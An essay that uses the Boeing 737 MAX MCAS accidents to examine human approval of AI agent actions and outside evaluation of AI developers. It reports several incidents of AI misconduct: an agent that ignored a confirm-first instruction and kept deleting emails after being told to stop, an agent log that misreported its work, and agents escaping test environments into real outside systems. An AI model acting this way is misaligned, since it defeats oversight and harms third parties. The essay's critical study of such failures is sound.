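Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced it in 2004 to describe learning machines, whose makers may be unable to predict their behaviour. MCAS, by contrast, followed fixed rules that Boeing had written, and an engineer who had those rules could have worked out the effect of a false reading with simple calculations.

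Boeing as a company both held control and was held responsible. It has admitted a crime, accepted civil responsibility for one of the crashes and paid billions of dollars. If this outcome seems inadequate, the fault lies in enforcement. Prosecutors twice chose agreements over convictions and accepted weaker supervision than Boeing had been willing to accept in 2024. The finding that Boeing broke the 2021 agreement suggests that this first settlement had not changed the company enough.

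Prosecutors charged Boeing with misleading the FAA, but no criminal charge has concerned the decision to let MCAS move the stabilizer based on a single sensor. More determined prosecutors might not have changed this, because FAA staff who reviewed the approval after the Lion Air crash found that it broke no certification rules. A company can therefore be punished for deceiving a regulator while its dangerous design passes as compliant. Only better standards for assessing such designs could close this gap in the rules.

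Responsibility is hardest to assign to individuals. Convicting Forkner would not have settled who was responsible, because he had little to do with how MCAS worked. Blaming Teal for what he did not know seems both too harsh and too easy. It is fair to hold him responsible for not asking, but also to hold Boeing's directors and senior executives responsible for a company in which a manager could approve a flight control change without anyone having to tell him what would happen if a single sensor failed.

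## What the accidents show about relying on people to supervise AI

Boeing made pilots the last safeguard against a false MCAS command. Many companies now give their employees a similar job by asking them to approve what an AI agent does. Agents use language models to carry out tasks, for example by running commands, sending messages or buying things. The accidents' relevance to that job depends partly on how closely MCAS resembled an AI system.

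### How far MCAS resembles an AI system

MCAS has little technical resemblance to a language model. MCAS was a short rule that Boeing's engineers wrote and could read. A language model gets most of its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, so no document sets out what it will do in every situation.

| | MCAS | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its behaviour | A fixed rule with a written specification | Training, followed by instructions and access to tools |
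| What it can do | Move the stabilizer | Anything its tools allow |
| Predicting a failure | An engineer could calculate the effect of a false reading | Developers can test many cases but not all of them |
| Correcting a failure | Engineers rewrite the rule | Developers retrain, instruct or restrict the model, then check for side effects |
| When a person can step in | After the stabilizer starts to move | Often before the action, if the agent has to ask |

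*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that agents are unpredictable by design. Developers build them to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions and failures, and people must judge an agent's actions while it runs. If that is right, an AI agent depends on its supervisor more than MCAS should have depended on pilots, because Boeing could have found and removed the MCAS failure before the aircraft flew.

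Supervising an AI agent is easier than supervising MCAS in another respect. MCAS acted first, and the pilots had to undo the result while alarms sounded and the ground was close. A company can make an agent wait for permission, and the employee who gives it is usually sitting at a desk. The failure of trained pilots with a simple rule therefore doesn't show that office workers must fail with a complicated model.

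Some writers have nevertheless treated MCAS as an early case of the problem of supervising AI. In the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid argued that MCAS was autonomous in effect, whatever Boeing had intended, because it made decisions about stalls without involving the pilots. On this view, the main difficulty is handover, when a person must suddenly take back control and needs the knowledge and time to do it. McDermid added the ethical principle that "ought implies can", so if pilots ought to override a system, its designers must make sure they are able to.

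Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, instead calls MCAS a failure of alignment, the term AI researchers use for making a system's behaviour match what people intend. The label fits in that MCAS followed its specification and still did what nobody wanted. But Tallam also attributes the failure to goal misgeneralization, which happens when a trained system applies a learned goal wrongly in a new situation. MCAS had learned no goal, and the paper itself describes it as a "static rule-based system". Tallam also criticizes MCAS for lacking adaptive learning, yet Boeing corrected it with better fixed rules.

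Although McDermid's label is broad enough to include a thermostat, it is more useful here because it draws attention to what the person taking over needs. That question arises whether engineers wrote the system's rules or trained it.

### When a person is a credible fallback

A human fallback is someone designers expect to notice and correct an automated system's failure in time. The accidents suggest seven conditions for relying on a human fallback.

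| Condition | What happened on the MAX |
|---|---|
| The person knows that the function exists and how it can fail | The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS |
| The person can see it acting | The trim wheel turned, but no message identified the cause |
| The person can tell a fault from normal behaviour | The stabilizer kept stopping and responding to the trim switch |
| The person has enough time | Lion Air 610 entered a dive less than a minute after the captain handed over control |
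| The person has means that work | The Ethiopian crew stopped MCAS but could not turn the trim wheel |
| The person has practised | No airline had trained its crews on an MCAS failure in a simulator |
| The tests included people like this one, facing the whole failure | Boeing used its own pilots and left out the other alarms |

People can succeed without meeting all of these conditions, as the crew from Denpasar did. But a designer who relies on people needs them to succeed almost every time, and one missing condition can be enough to make them fail.

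The last condition concerns the designer more than the supervisor. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe, who studies the governance of algorithmic systems, applies Nancy Leveson's ideas about safety to AI. Dobbe advises designers to assume that users will understand a system differently from the people who built it. Only tests with ordinary users can show how large that difference is.

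### How well people catch AI errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the controlled experiment closest to the MAX failure. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each worked on six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent produced correct code. In another two, it made a mistake that caused automatic checks to fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it made a silent mistake, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

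Participants readily noticed mistakes that made the automatic checks fail, but they failed to correct 43 of the 71 silent mistakes (61 percent) for which the researchers had results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. A silent mistake resembles a miscalibrated sensor because both pass the automatic checks, so a person has to suspect a problem without being warned.

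Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the silent mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Taking more time probably helped, but these figures exaggerate its effect because participants must have spent part of the extra time repairing the code.

Practice had a more mixed effect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent mistakes they corrected rose from 28 to 51 percent, although their confidence barely changed. They corrected half of the silent mistakes that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. That comparison rests on very few tasks, but it suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than other participants, so using an agent every day doesn't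 seem to give people practice in catching its mistakes.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied how people approve an agent's actions rather than its finished work. The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 40 percent of the unrequested actions (96 of 238) and took an average of 142 seconds over all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

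Not all of those approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the approval rate was still 32 percent. The experiment was a simulation in which nobody could lose money or files, so people may be more careful with their own accounts.

A second group of 44 people saw only ten requests, because an AI model had already approved the other eight, which were for harmless actions. They had about 12 seconds for each request, 50 percent more than the first group, but approved 46 percent of the unrequested actions. Seeing fewer requests therefore did not make people better at judging them.

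These experiments mostly bear on whether people recognize a fault and take enough time over it. Other research covers the remaining conditions.

People who use an AI agent know that it exists, whereas the Lion Air pilots did not know about MCAS. But knowing about an agent's dangers may not make people careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved some kinds of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than developers who knew of none. Heavy users may be more likely both to hear of incidents and to approve requests quickly, so the survey cannot show whether knowing about incidents affects how carefully developers check requests.

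A request for approval can hide information the user needs to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the agent displayed a command without explaining how it would affect the files. Even a short command can run a long script that the user never sees.

An agent's record of its own work can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a restaurant order and believed the entry, though the cart held only two. The Ethiopian captain had the same problem with his airspeed display. He could have checked it against the standby instrument, and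 the participant could have checked the cart, but both would first have had to suspect an error.

In a later study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, another 12 people used a redesigned screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the higher confidence is still a concern because a confident supervisor has less reason to check again.

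An approval step works only if software blocks the action until someone approves it, because an agent can ignore a written instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Even an enforced approval step helps only if it comes before the harm is done.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers corrected 57 percent of the silent mistakes and beginners 17 percent. A company that tested an agent with its best engineers would therefore expect too much of everyone else, much as Boeing did when it tested MCAS with its own pilots. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most AI benchmarks measure whether an agent can complete a task by itself, not whether a person can tell when it has gone wrong.

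Expertise makes people less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but it does not fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones.

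### A hypothetical approval job

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent manages a company's supplier accounts, and one employee must approve each payment, message or change to a supplier's details. The agent makes 60 requests an hour for eight hours a day. One request in 200 would cause harm, an average of 2.4 a day.

The employee can glance at a request, which takes eight seconds and misses 40 percent of the harmful ones, close to the rate Yan found. A careful check against the company's records takes two minutes and misses 10 percent. The 10 percent figure is an assumption, and it is optimistic compared with the results for advanced programmers.

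Suppose the employee has *t* seconds for each request on average and checks a share *c* of them carefully. The time must add up, so

120*c* + 8(1 − *c*) = *t*, which gives *c* = (*t* − 8) / 112

up to a maximum of 1. The share of harmful requests that the employee approves is then

0.1*c* + 0.4(1 − *c*) = 0.4 − 0.3*c*

| Requests per hour | Minutes per hour spent on them | Checked carefully | Harmful requests approved | Harmful approvals per day |
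|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 6% | 38% | 0.9 |
| 60 | 60 | 46% | 26% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 15 | 33% | 30% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 40 | 100% | 10% | 0.2 |

An employee who has other work to do and spends 15 minutes an hour reviewing the agent's requests will approve almost one harmful request a day. If the employee gave up all other work, that number would fall by only about a third. To check every request carefully, the company would need two people working full time, which might cost more than the agent saves.

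In the last two rows, the company lets the agent carry out harmless, reversible actions without asking. This leaves 20 requests an hour, which are assumed to include all the harmful ones. This is the most effective change in the table, but only if the employee uses the extra time to check properly. In Yan's experiment, the people who saw fewer requests spent longer on each one but did no better.

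The real miss rate would probably be higher. Yan's participants made 18 decisions, more than a third of them about unrequested actions, while this employee makes 480 a day and nearly always has good reason to approve. Software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describe becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when under pressure. In 80 of the reports about agents and users' files, the user had stopped checking altogether by switching on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests in a single session.

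### What EU law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 covers how providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them, and Article 26 covers deployers, the organizations that use them.

| Condition | Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|
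| Knowledge of how the system can fail | Providers must enable supervisors to understand its capabilities and limits |
| Seeing it act and recognizing a fault | Supervisors must be able to monitor it, detect anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of their own tendency to over-trust it |
| Enough time | No specific requirement, though deployers must give supervisors the necessary support |
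| Means that work | Supervisors must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state |
| Practice | Deployers must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Representative tests | No requirement in either article |

The requirement for a safe state makes sense because stopping MCAS did not make the Ethiopian aircraft safe. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and to suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities if they think the system presents a risk. These duties might have helped after the flight from Denpasar, when the captain's log entry did not mention the cutout switches.

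The two articles are weakest on time and testing, where Boeing's assumptions about pilots also failed. A deployer could train an employee, give them a stop button and the authority to refuse requests, and then send them 60 requests an hour. A court or regulator might decide that this oversight was ineffective, but the text sets no limit on workload and no acceptable miss rate. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) also notes that people disagree about what the necessary skills, training and authority involve.

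Neither article applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments delaying many of the high-risk obligations are now in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most coding agents and office assistants are not high-risk systems, so the articles will not cover them. The articles would not have covered MCAS either, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

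### When imperfect supervision still helps

A defender of human approval could accept all these miss rates and still want a person to check, because supervisors provided real benefits that would have been lost without them. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment corrected 28 mistakes that the automatic checks had passed. Yan's first group refused 60 percent of the unrequested actions and approved 94 percent of the actions the task needed.

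People can also catch different kinds of errors than machines do. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents. Excluding errors caught by the person or agent that made them, the human caught between 8 and 18 percent of those corrected. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the human noticed when results made no physical sense. Even a small share of corrections can be valuable if nothing else in the system would have made them.

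*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three expert reviewers assessed 280 runs of an AI research system without knowing how each study had been produced. The researchers counted a failure as contained if the human supervisor found a design flaw and refused to approve publication. This is a reasonable measure of safety and suits research, where a supervisor can wait days before approving a paper, but it provides little evidence about how well human oversight works when a decision must be made within eight seconds.

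Whether an imperfect supervisor adds safety depends heavily on whether the company keeps its other safeguards. Suppose an automatic check stops 90 percent of harmful actions and a person stops 60 percent of those that reach them. Together they let 4 percent through, compared with 10 percent for the check alone. But if the company removes the check because a person approves everything anyway, 40 percent get through, four times as many as with the check alone. Boeing made a similar choice when it counted on pilots to correct MCAS and left the system dependent on one sensor.

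The benefit also depends on how bad a single miss would be. Stopping 60 percent of unwanted purchases is worthwhile when the company can return the rest, but that rate is far too low when one miss can kill everyone on an aircraft. The original MAX could tolerate at most about one crew failure in 100 attempts, and the people in these AI experiments failed 40 to 60 times as often. Their tasks were very different, so the figures do not predict how a trained operator would perform in a power station or a hospital. But they are a strong reason to require developers to measure a supervisor's reliability before counting on it.

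If a company cannot show that the people supervising an AI agent are reliable enough, it should limit what the agent can do. Otherwise the employee who clicked "approve" may be blamed for a failure they had little control over. Boeing eventually put firm limits on MCAS. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers called for agents that have firm limits, show what they are doing or can undo their actions.

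## What the accidents show about who should assess AI systems

Someone has to check whether an AI agent's limits hold and whether the people supervising it are reliable enough. On the MAX, Boeing employees acting for the FAA did much of the equivalent checking. Five questions help judge any such arrangement: who picks the assessors, who pays them, what they may see, whom they must tell, and who can stop a release.

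Boeing picked and paid its authorized representatives, but they had a formal duty to the FAA, which could refuse to certify the MAX. They could read Boeing's internal documents, and at least four of them had handled those that recorded the test pilot's slow response. Apparently, none of them passed the finding on to the FAA.

AI companies' outside assessors are more independent than Boeing's representatives were, but they usually see less. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, no regulator has to approve a model before its release.

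### The arrangements in December 2026

Developers still do most of the assessment themselves, under safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These documents set out which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company will test for them and what safeguards it must apply if it finds them. Each company writes its own framework, runs the tests, judges the results and can revise the rules. OpenAI describes outside evaluations as a supplement to those it conducts under its own framework.

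The best-known outside tester is METR, a nonprofit that studies what advanced models can do without human help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. Developers cooperated in 12 of them, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Cooperation has come with restrictions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

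The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests models before release. It doesn't depend on developers for money, but it needs their agreement to get early access and cannot block a release.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading developer to give outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access". Under the pledge, the evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models (the pledge is quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, but the two companies have since carried out the idea quite differently.

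Anthropic began giving METR access in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

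OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type and has provisionally agreed to test its monitoring. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks to review tests for deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

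On 29 September, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced these arrangements, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and send the reports to a board committee. The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method.

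Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand information, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers are closer to the FAA's power to ground an aircraft than to its power to refuse a certificate, because a company does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

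| Arrangement | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor may see | Whom the assessor must tell | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's authorized representatives | Boeing | Boeing | Internal documents | The FAA | The FAA |
| A developer's own framework | The developer | The developer | Potentially everything | Its managers | The developer |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, with free use of models | Nearly what Anthropic's risk staff see | No authority, but METR will publish | Anthropic |
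| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce, with free computing and equipment | Selected models, tests and records | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | Taxpayers | What developers agree to provide | The UK government | The developer |
| White House accord | Each company | Left open | Left open | A committee of the company's board | The company |
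| European Commission | The Commission | The EU | What the Commission demands | The Commission | The Commission, after release in the EU |

State lawmakers in the US have tried to fill some of these gaps. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the assessors. As introduced, AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Because certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits, they would have had a good reason to seek it, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

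### The case for assessment inside the developer

JATR's reviewers did not conclude from the MAX accidents that assessors should have nothing to do with the company they assess. They made no recommendation on whether delegation was desirable in general, and asked whether the FAA could make the process less bureaucratic so that people communicated better. JATR's chairman pointed out in the October 2019 letter accompanying its findings that US airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. That figure covers the whole certification system, so it can't prove that delegation is safe, but it makes rejecting delegation outright hard to defend.

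AI needs inside assessors even more, because so few outsiders know how the systems work. The inquiry into a serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows what happens without them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Outsiders working this way can find important things but can't be confident they have found everything.

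Working inside a company is also of limited use to assessors if the company decides what they see. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

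The MAX accidents show why assessors need to see internal messages. In one email, an engineer asked about the reliance on a single sensor. Boeing's reasons for dismissing repeated MCAS activation were in another email, not in the certification documents. An assessor given only selected files and approved interviews could have spent months at Boeing without learning of either. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* was reporting concerns that OpenAI's restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

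Being paid by the company under assessment creates a different weakness. METR takes no payment for its assessments, and announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either. But Anthropic will pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company. That is a sensible minimum, because a consultant protecting a large commercial relationship has much the same reason to keep quiet as an employee protecting a career.

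A nonprofit evaluator that refuses payment still faces some of this pressure, because it needs access to advanced models and a company can choose a friendlier evaluator next time. Gyges argues that METR is too small, too close socially to AI company staff, and too dependent on Anthropic's permission to be a meaningful check. METR discloses the social ties. The dependence on permission is the strongest criticism, because METR could hire more people and replace conflicted staff but cannot give itself a right to continued access.

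An assessor inside the company also depends on employees being willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not settle it. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear could make interviews less useful, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

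On balance, an assessor is best placed inside the developer, but paid by someone else and given a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to this, but METR still lacks that right.

### Reassess when capability or permissions change

Boeing's engineers gave MCAS four times as much authority and removed one of the two conditions for activating it, but the stabilizer's safety document still described the weaker version. The FAA's process for modified aircraft did not prevent this. JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, which worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how systems and people interact. JATR recommended evaluating every change as part of a system that includes the whole aircraft, its crew and its mechanics.

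An AI system can change as much even if its model stays the same. A company might let an agent send payments that it could previously only draft, connect it to the internet, or stop requiring a person to approve its actions. Each change can turn a harmless mistake into a harmful one, as the MCAS redesign did with a false sensor reading. A developer should have to reassess the system before making such a change.

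An annual audit would often come too late. Boeing managers approved the stronger MCAS in March 2016, and the FAA certified the aircraft less than a year later. An auditor who visited each January would have seen the weak version in 2016 and the strong one in 2017, with perhaps two months to understand it before certification. AI developers release models in less time than Boeing took to get the stronger MCAS certified.

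Testing only the finished product has a similar problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the July incident at OpenAI arose well before outsiders usually test a model. Developers also use powerful models internally before the public can. The time to test is therefore when a system first gains a dangerous capability or permission, even if the company has no plan to sell it yet.

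Developers adjust their systems constantly, and a full assessment after every change would take up most of their time. JATR proposed making the effort proportional to the effect of the change on the whole aircraft. But someone has to estimate that effect first, and Boeing's engineers thought MCAS was "small in comparison" with other systems. It would be safer to agree in advance on changes that require a new assessment, such as access to a new kind of tool, the removal of a safeguard or a large jump in a capability test. The developer would then have to reassess the system, but could still dispute how much work was necessary.

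### Assess the whole system, including the test

No analysis of the original MCAS considered the false sensor reading, the alarms, the moving stabilizer and the crew together. An AI model's safety likewise depends on the tools, monitors, permissions and people around it. Apollo argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, for instance on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

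OpenAI's four assessors could repeat Boeing's mistake of dividing the problem into parts that are too separate. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each have their own subject, duration and terms of access. One team may notice what another misses, but each could also reach a reassuring conclusion about its own part while nobody examines a failure that begins in training, gets past a weak test and is then missed because monitoring did not cover it. At least one assessor needs to be responsible for following a problem across those parts, and to have the access to do it.

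The test environment is also part of the system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later disclosed that its Claude models had got out of test environments meant to be sealed off and entered outside organizations' real systems. Tom's Guide reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research and then began investigating Anthropic's.

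These incidents reverse the usual purpose of a test, which is to find out what a system might do before it can hurt anyone. The people at the affected organizations had not agreed to take part and had no control over the models. Much like airline passengers, they depended on checks they could not see.

When a developer hires a contractor to build or run such a test, the contractor knows how the environment connects to the outside world, while the developer knows more about what the model can do. Each may easily assume that the other has confirmed that the model cannot get out, leaving neither responsible for checking. Similarly, neither Rockwell Collins nor Boeing noticed that a software repair had disabled the AOA Disagree alert on most aircraft.

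A contractor that promises a sealed environment and doesn't provide one shares the blame. But the developer should remain primarily responsible, because it decides to put a powerful model in that environment and can refuse to begin until someone has checked that it is sealed. Anthropic accepts this principle for outside evaluators, writing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility".

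Courts may yet address the developer's share of the responsibility. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. OpenAI has yet to answer this allegation at trial.

### Give assessors someone outside to tell

The duty Boeing's authorized representatives owed the FAA may have been too vague to make them report the pilot's slow response. A representative could think that the finding was already in the right document, that a colleague had dealt with it, or that the overall rating accounted for it.

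A clearer rule would require an assessor to report any evidence that contradicts a safety claim, even if the developer can explain it. That rule would clearly have covered the November 2012 test, because Boeing was claiming that pilots would respond in time. The FAA might still have accepted Boeing's explanation, but it could have asked how often pilots were that slow.

Current arrangements for assessing AI mostly allow assessors to speak but don't require them to warn an authority. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars it from publishing results about models used only inside OpenAI. Those results go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a further restriction on Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish what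 employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

A board committee is useful to send serious findings to because it can overrule managers. If Boeing's directors had learned of the pilot's slow response in 2015, they could have asked questions that Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, did not know to ask. But directors also answer for the company's success, and under the accord they are asked to oversee the same controls whose failure would embarrass them. Serious findings therefore need to reach someone who loses nothing if the release is late.

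Developers reasonably worry that details of a dangerous capability could help criminals and that evidence about training could help competitors. This is a better argument against immediate publication than against a confidential report to a government body. METR has already shown that an assessor can use secret evidence responsibly. When it wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of a risk report, along with a draft of an internal review. It tried to indicate where such evidence had affected its conclusions.

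Apollo and Transluce have also won the right to explain publicly how restrictions limited their work. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. This improves on a brief statement that an outside expert has reviewed a model, because it helps readers discount a weak assessment, though they still won't know what the assessor would have found with more access.

Reporting to government requires a government body that can understand the reports and act on them. The FAA received a lot of information from Boeing and still missed the importance of MCAS. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI models. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), it asks developers to give the government a month of access to these models before release, instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft. A month may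 be enough to run prepared tests, but it is a short time to discover that the developer tested for the wrong thing.

### Name one person who must understand it

Teal approved the stronger MCAS without knowing its main weaknesses. A rule that one named person must understand a system before approving it would have forced somebody to tell him about them. Such a rule would be useful mainly because the approver would have to learn about the system first, and less because there would be someone to punish afterwards.

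Nobody can understand a large language model the way an engineer could understand MCAS. The approver would still need to know what the system is permitted to do, what the worst test results were, which questions the tests could not answer, which safeguards prevent the worst outcomes, and what happens if one of those safeguards fails. An executive who cannot explain these points in a few pages is not ready to approve the release.

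The person who signs must have the authority and time to refuse. Otherwise, the rule would create another moral crumple zone, with a junior safety manager signing for decisions that more powerful people had already made. The accord's board committee does not solve this, because it receives reports about controls and does not have to approve each model. It also spreads responsibility among several directors.

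A signature can also become a formality, as Teal's reliance on Boeing's process showed. One protection would be to attach every unresolved safety objection to the approval, with a written answer that the approver has to accept or reject. The engineers' question about the sensor would then have reached Teal, whether or not their colleagues found it persuasive.

### Did Boeing normalize deviance?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite the MAX in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, mainly as an example of weakened independent oversight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. NASA's engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Such drift doesn't require malice. Barkett and colleagues identify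 four causes, all of which they see at AI companies: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, organizational barriers to information, and the weakening of independent oversight.

Their account of the aircraft contains some mistakes. They write that MCAS came to rely on one sensor as its authority grew, but the first version also relied on one sensor. They also write that neither crew could override MCAS, although the Lion Air captain did so more than 20 times and the Ethiopian crew cut its power. These errors barely weaken their argument, which is about organizations. Their example of FAA managers overruling the agency's own engineers is a more serious problem, because the House committee's main examples of this did not involve MCAS. One concerned the MAX's rudder cables, and the other concerned lightning protection on a different Boeing airliner, the 787.

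The central idea only partly fits the design of MCAS. Boeing chose the single sensor before the MAX carried passengers, so a record of safe flights can't have made that choice look acceptable. FAA staff later found that the approval broke no rules, so it is difficult to say what Boeing was deviating from. An explanation without wrongdoers also doesn't account for the misleading information about MCAS that Boeing admits its employees gave the FAA.

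The idea fits Boeing's assumptions about pilots better, which the company had used for all its models. It best fits the FAA's reasoning after the first crash, when the agency treated the safe landing of the flight from Denpasar as evidence that an average crew could cope. Barkett and colleagues do not mention this case of false confidence from a single success. Organizational barriers also explain well why Teal knew so little.

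Their comparison with AI companies is useful but probably too lenient on them. They call the developers' frameworks self-certification, the same arrangement they see at Boeing. But Boeing's representatives used authority that the FAA had delegated and could take back, while no one has delegated authority to the AI developers who write their own frameworks.

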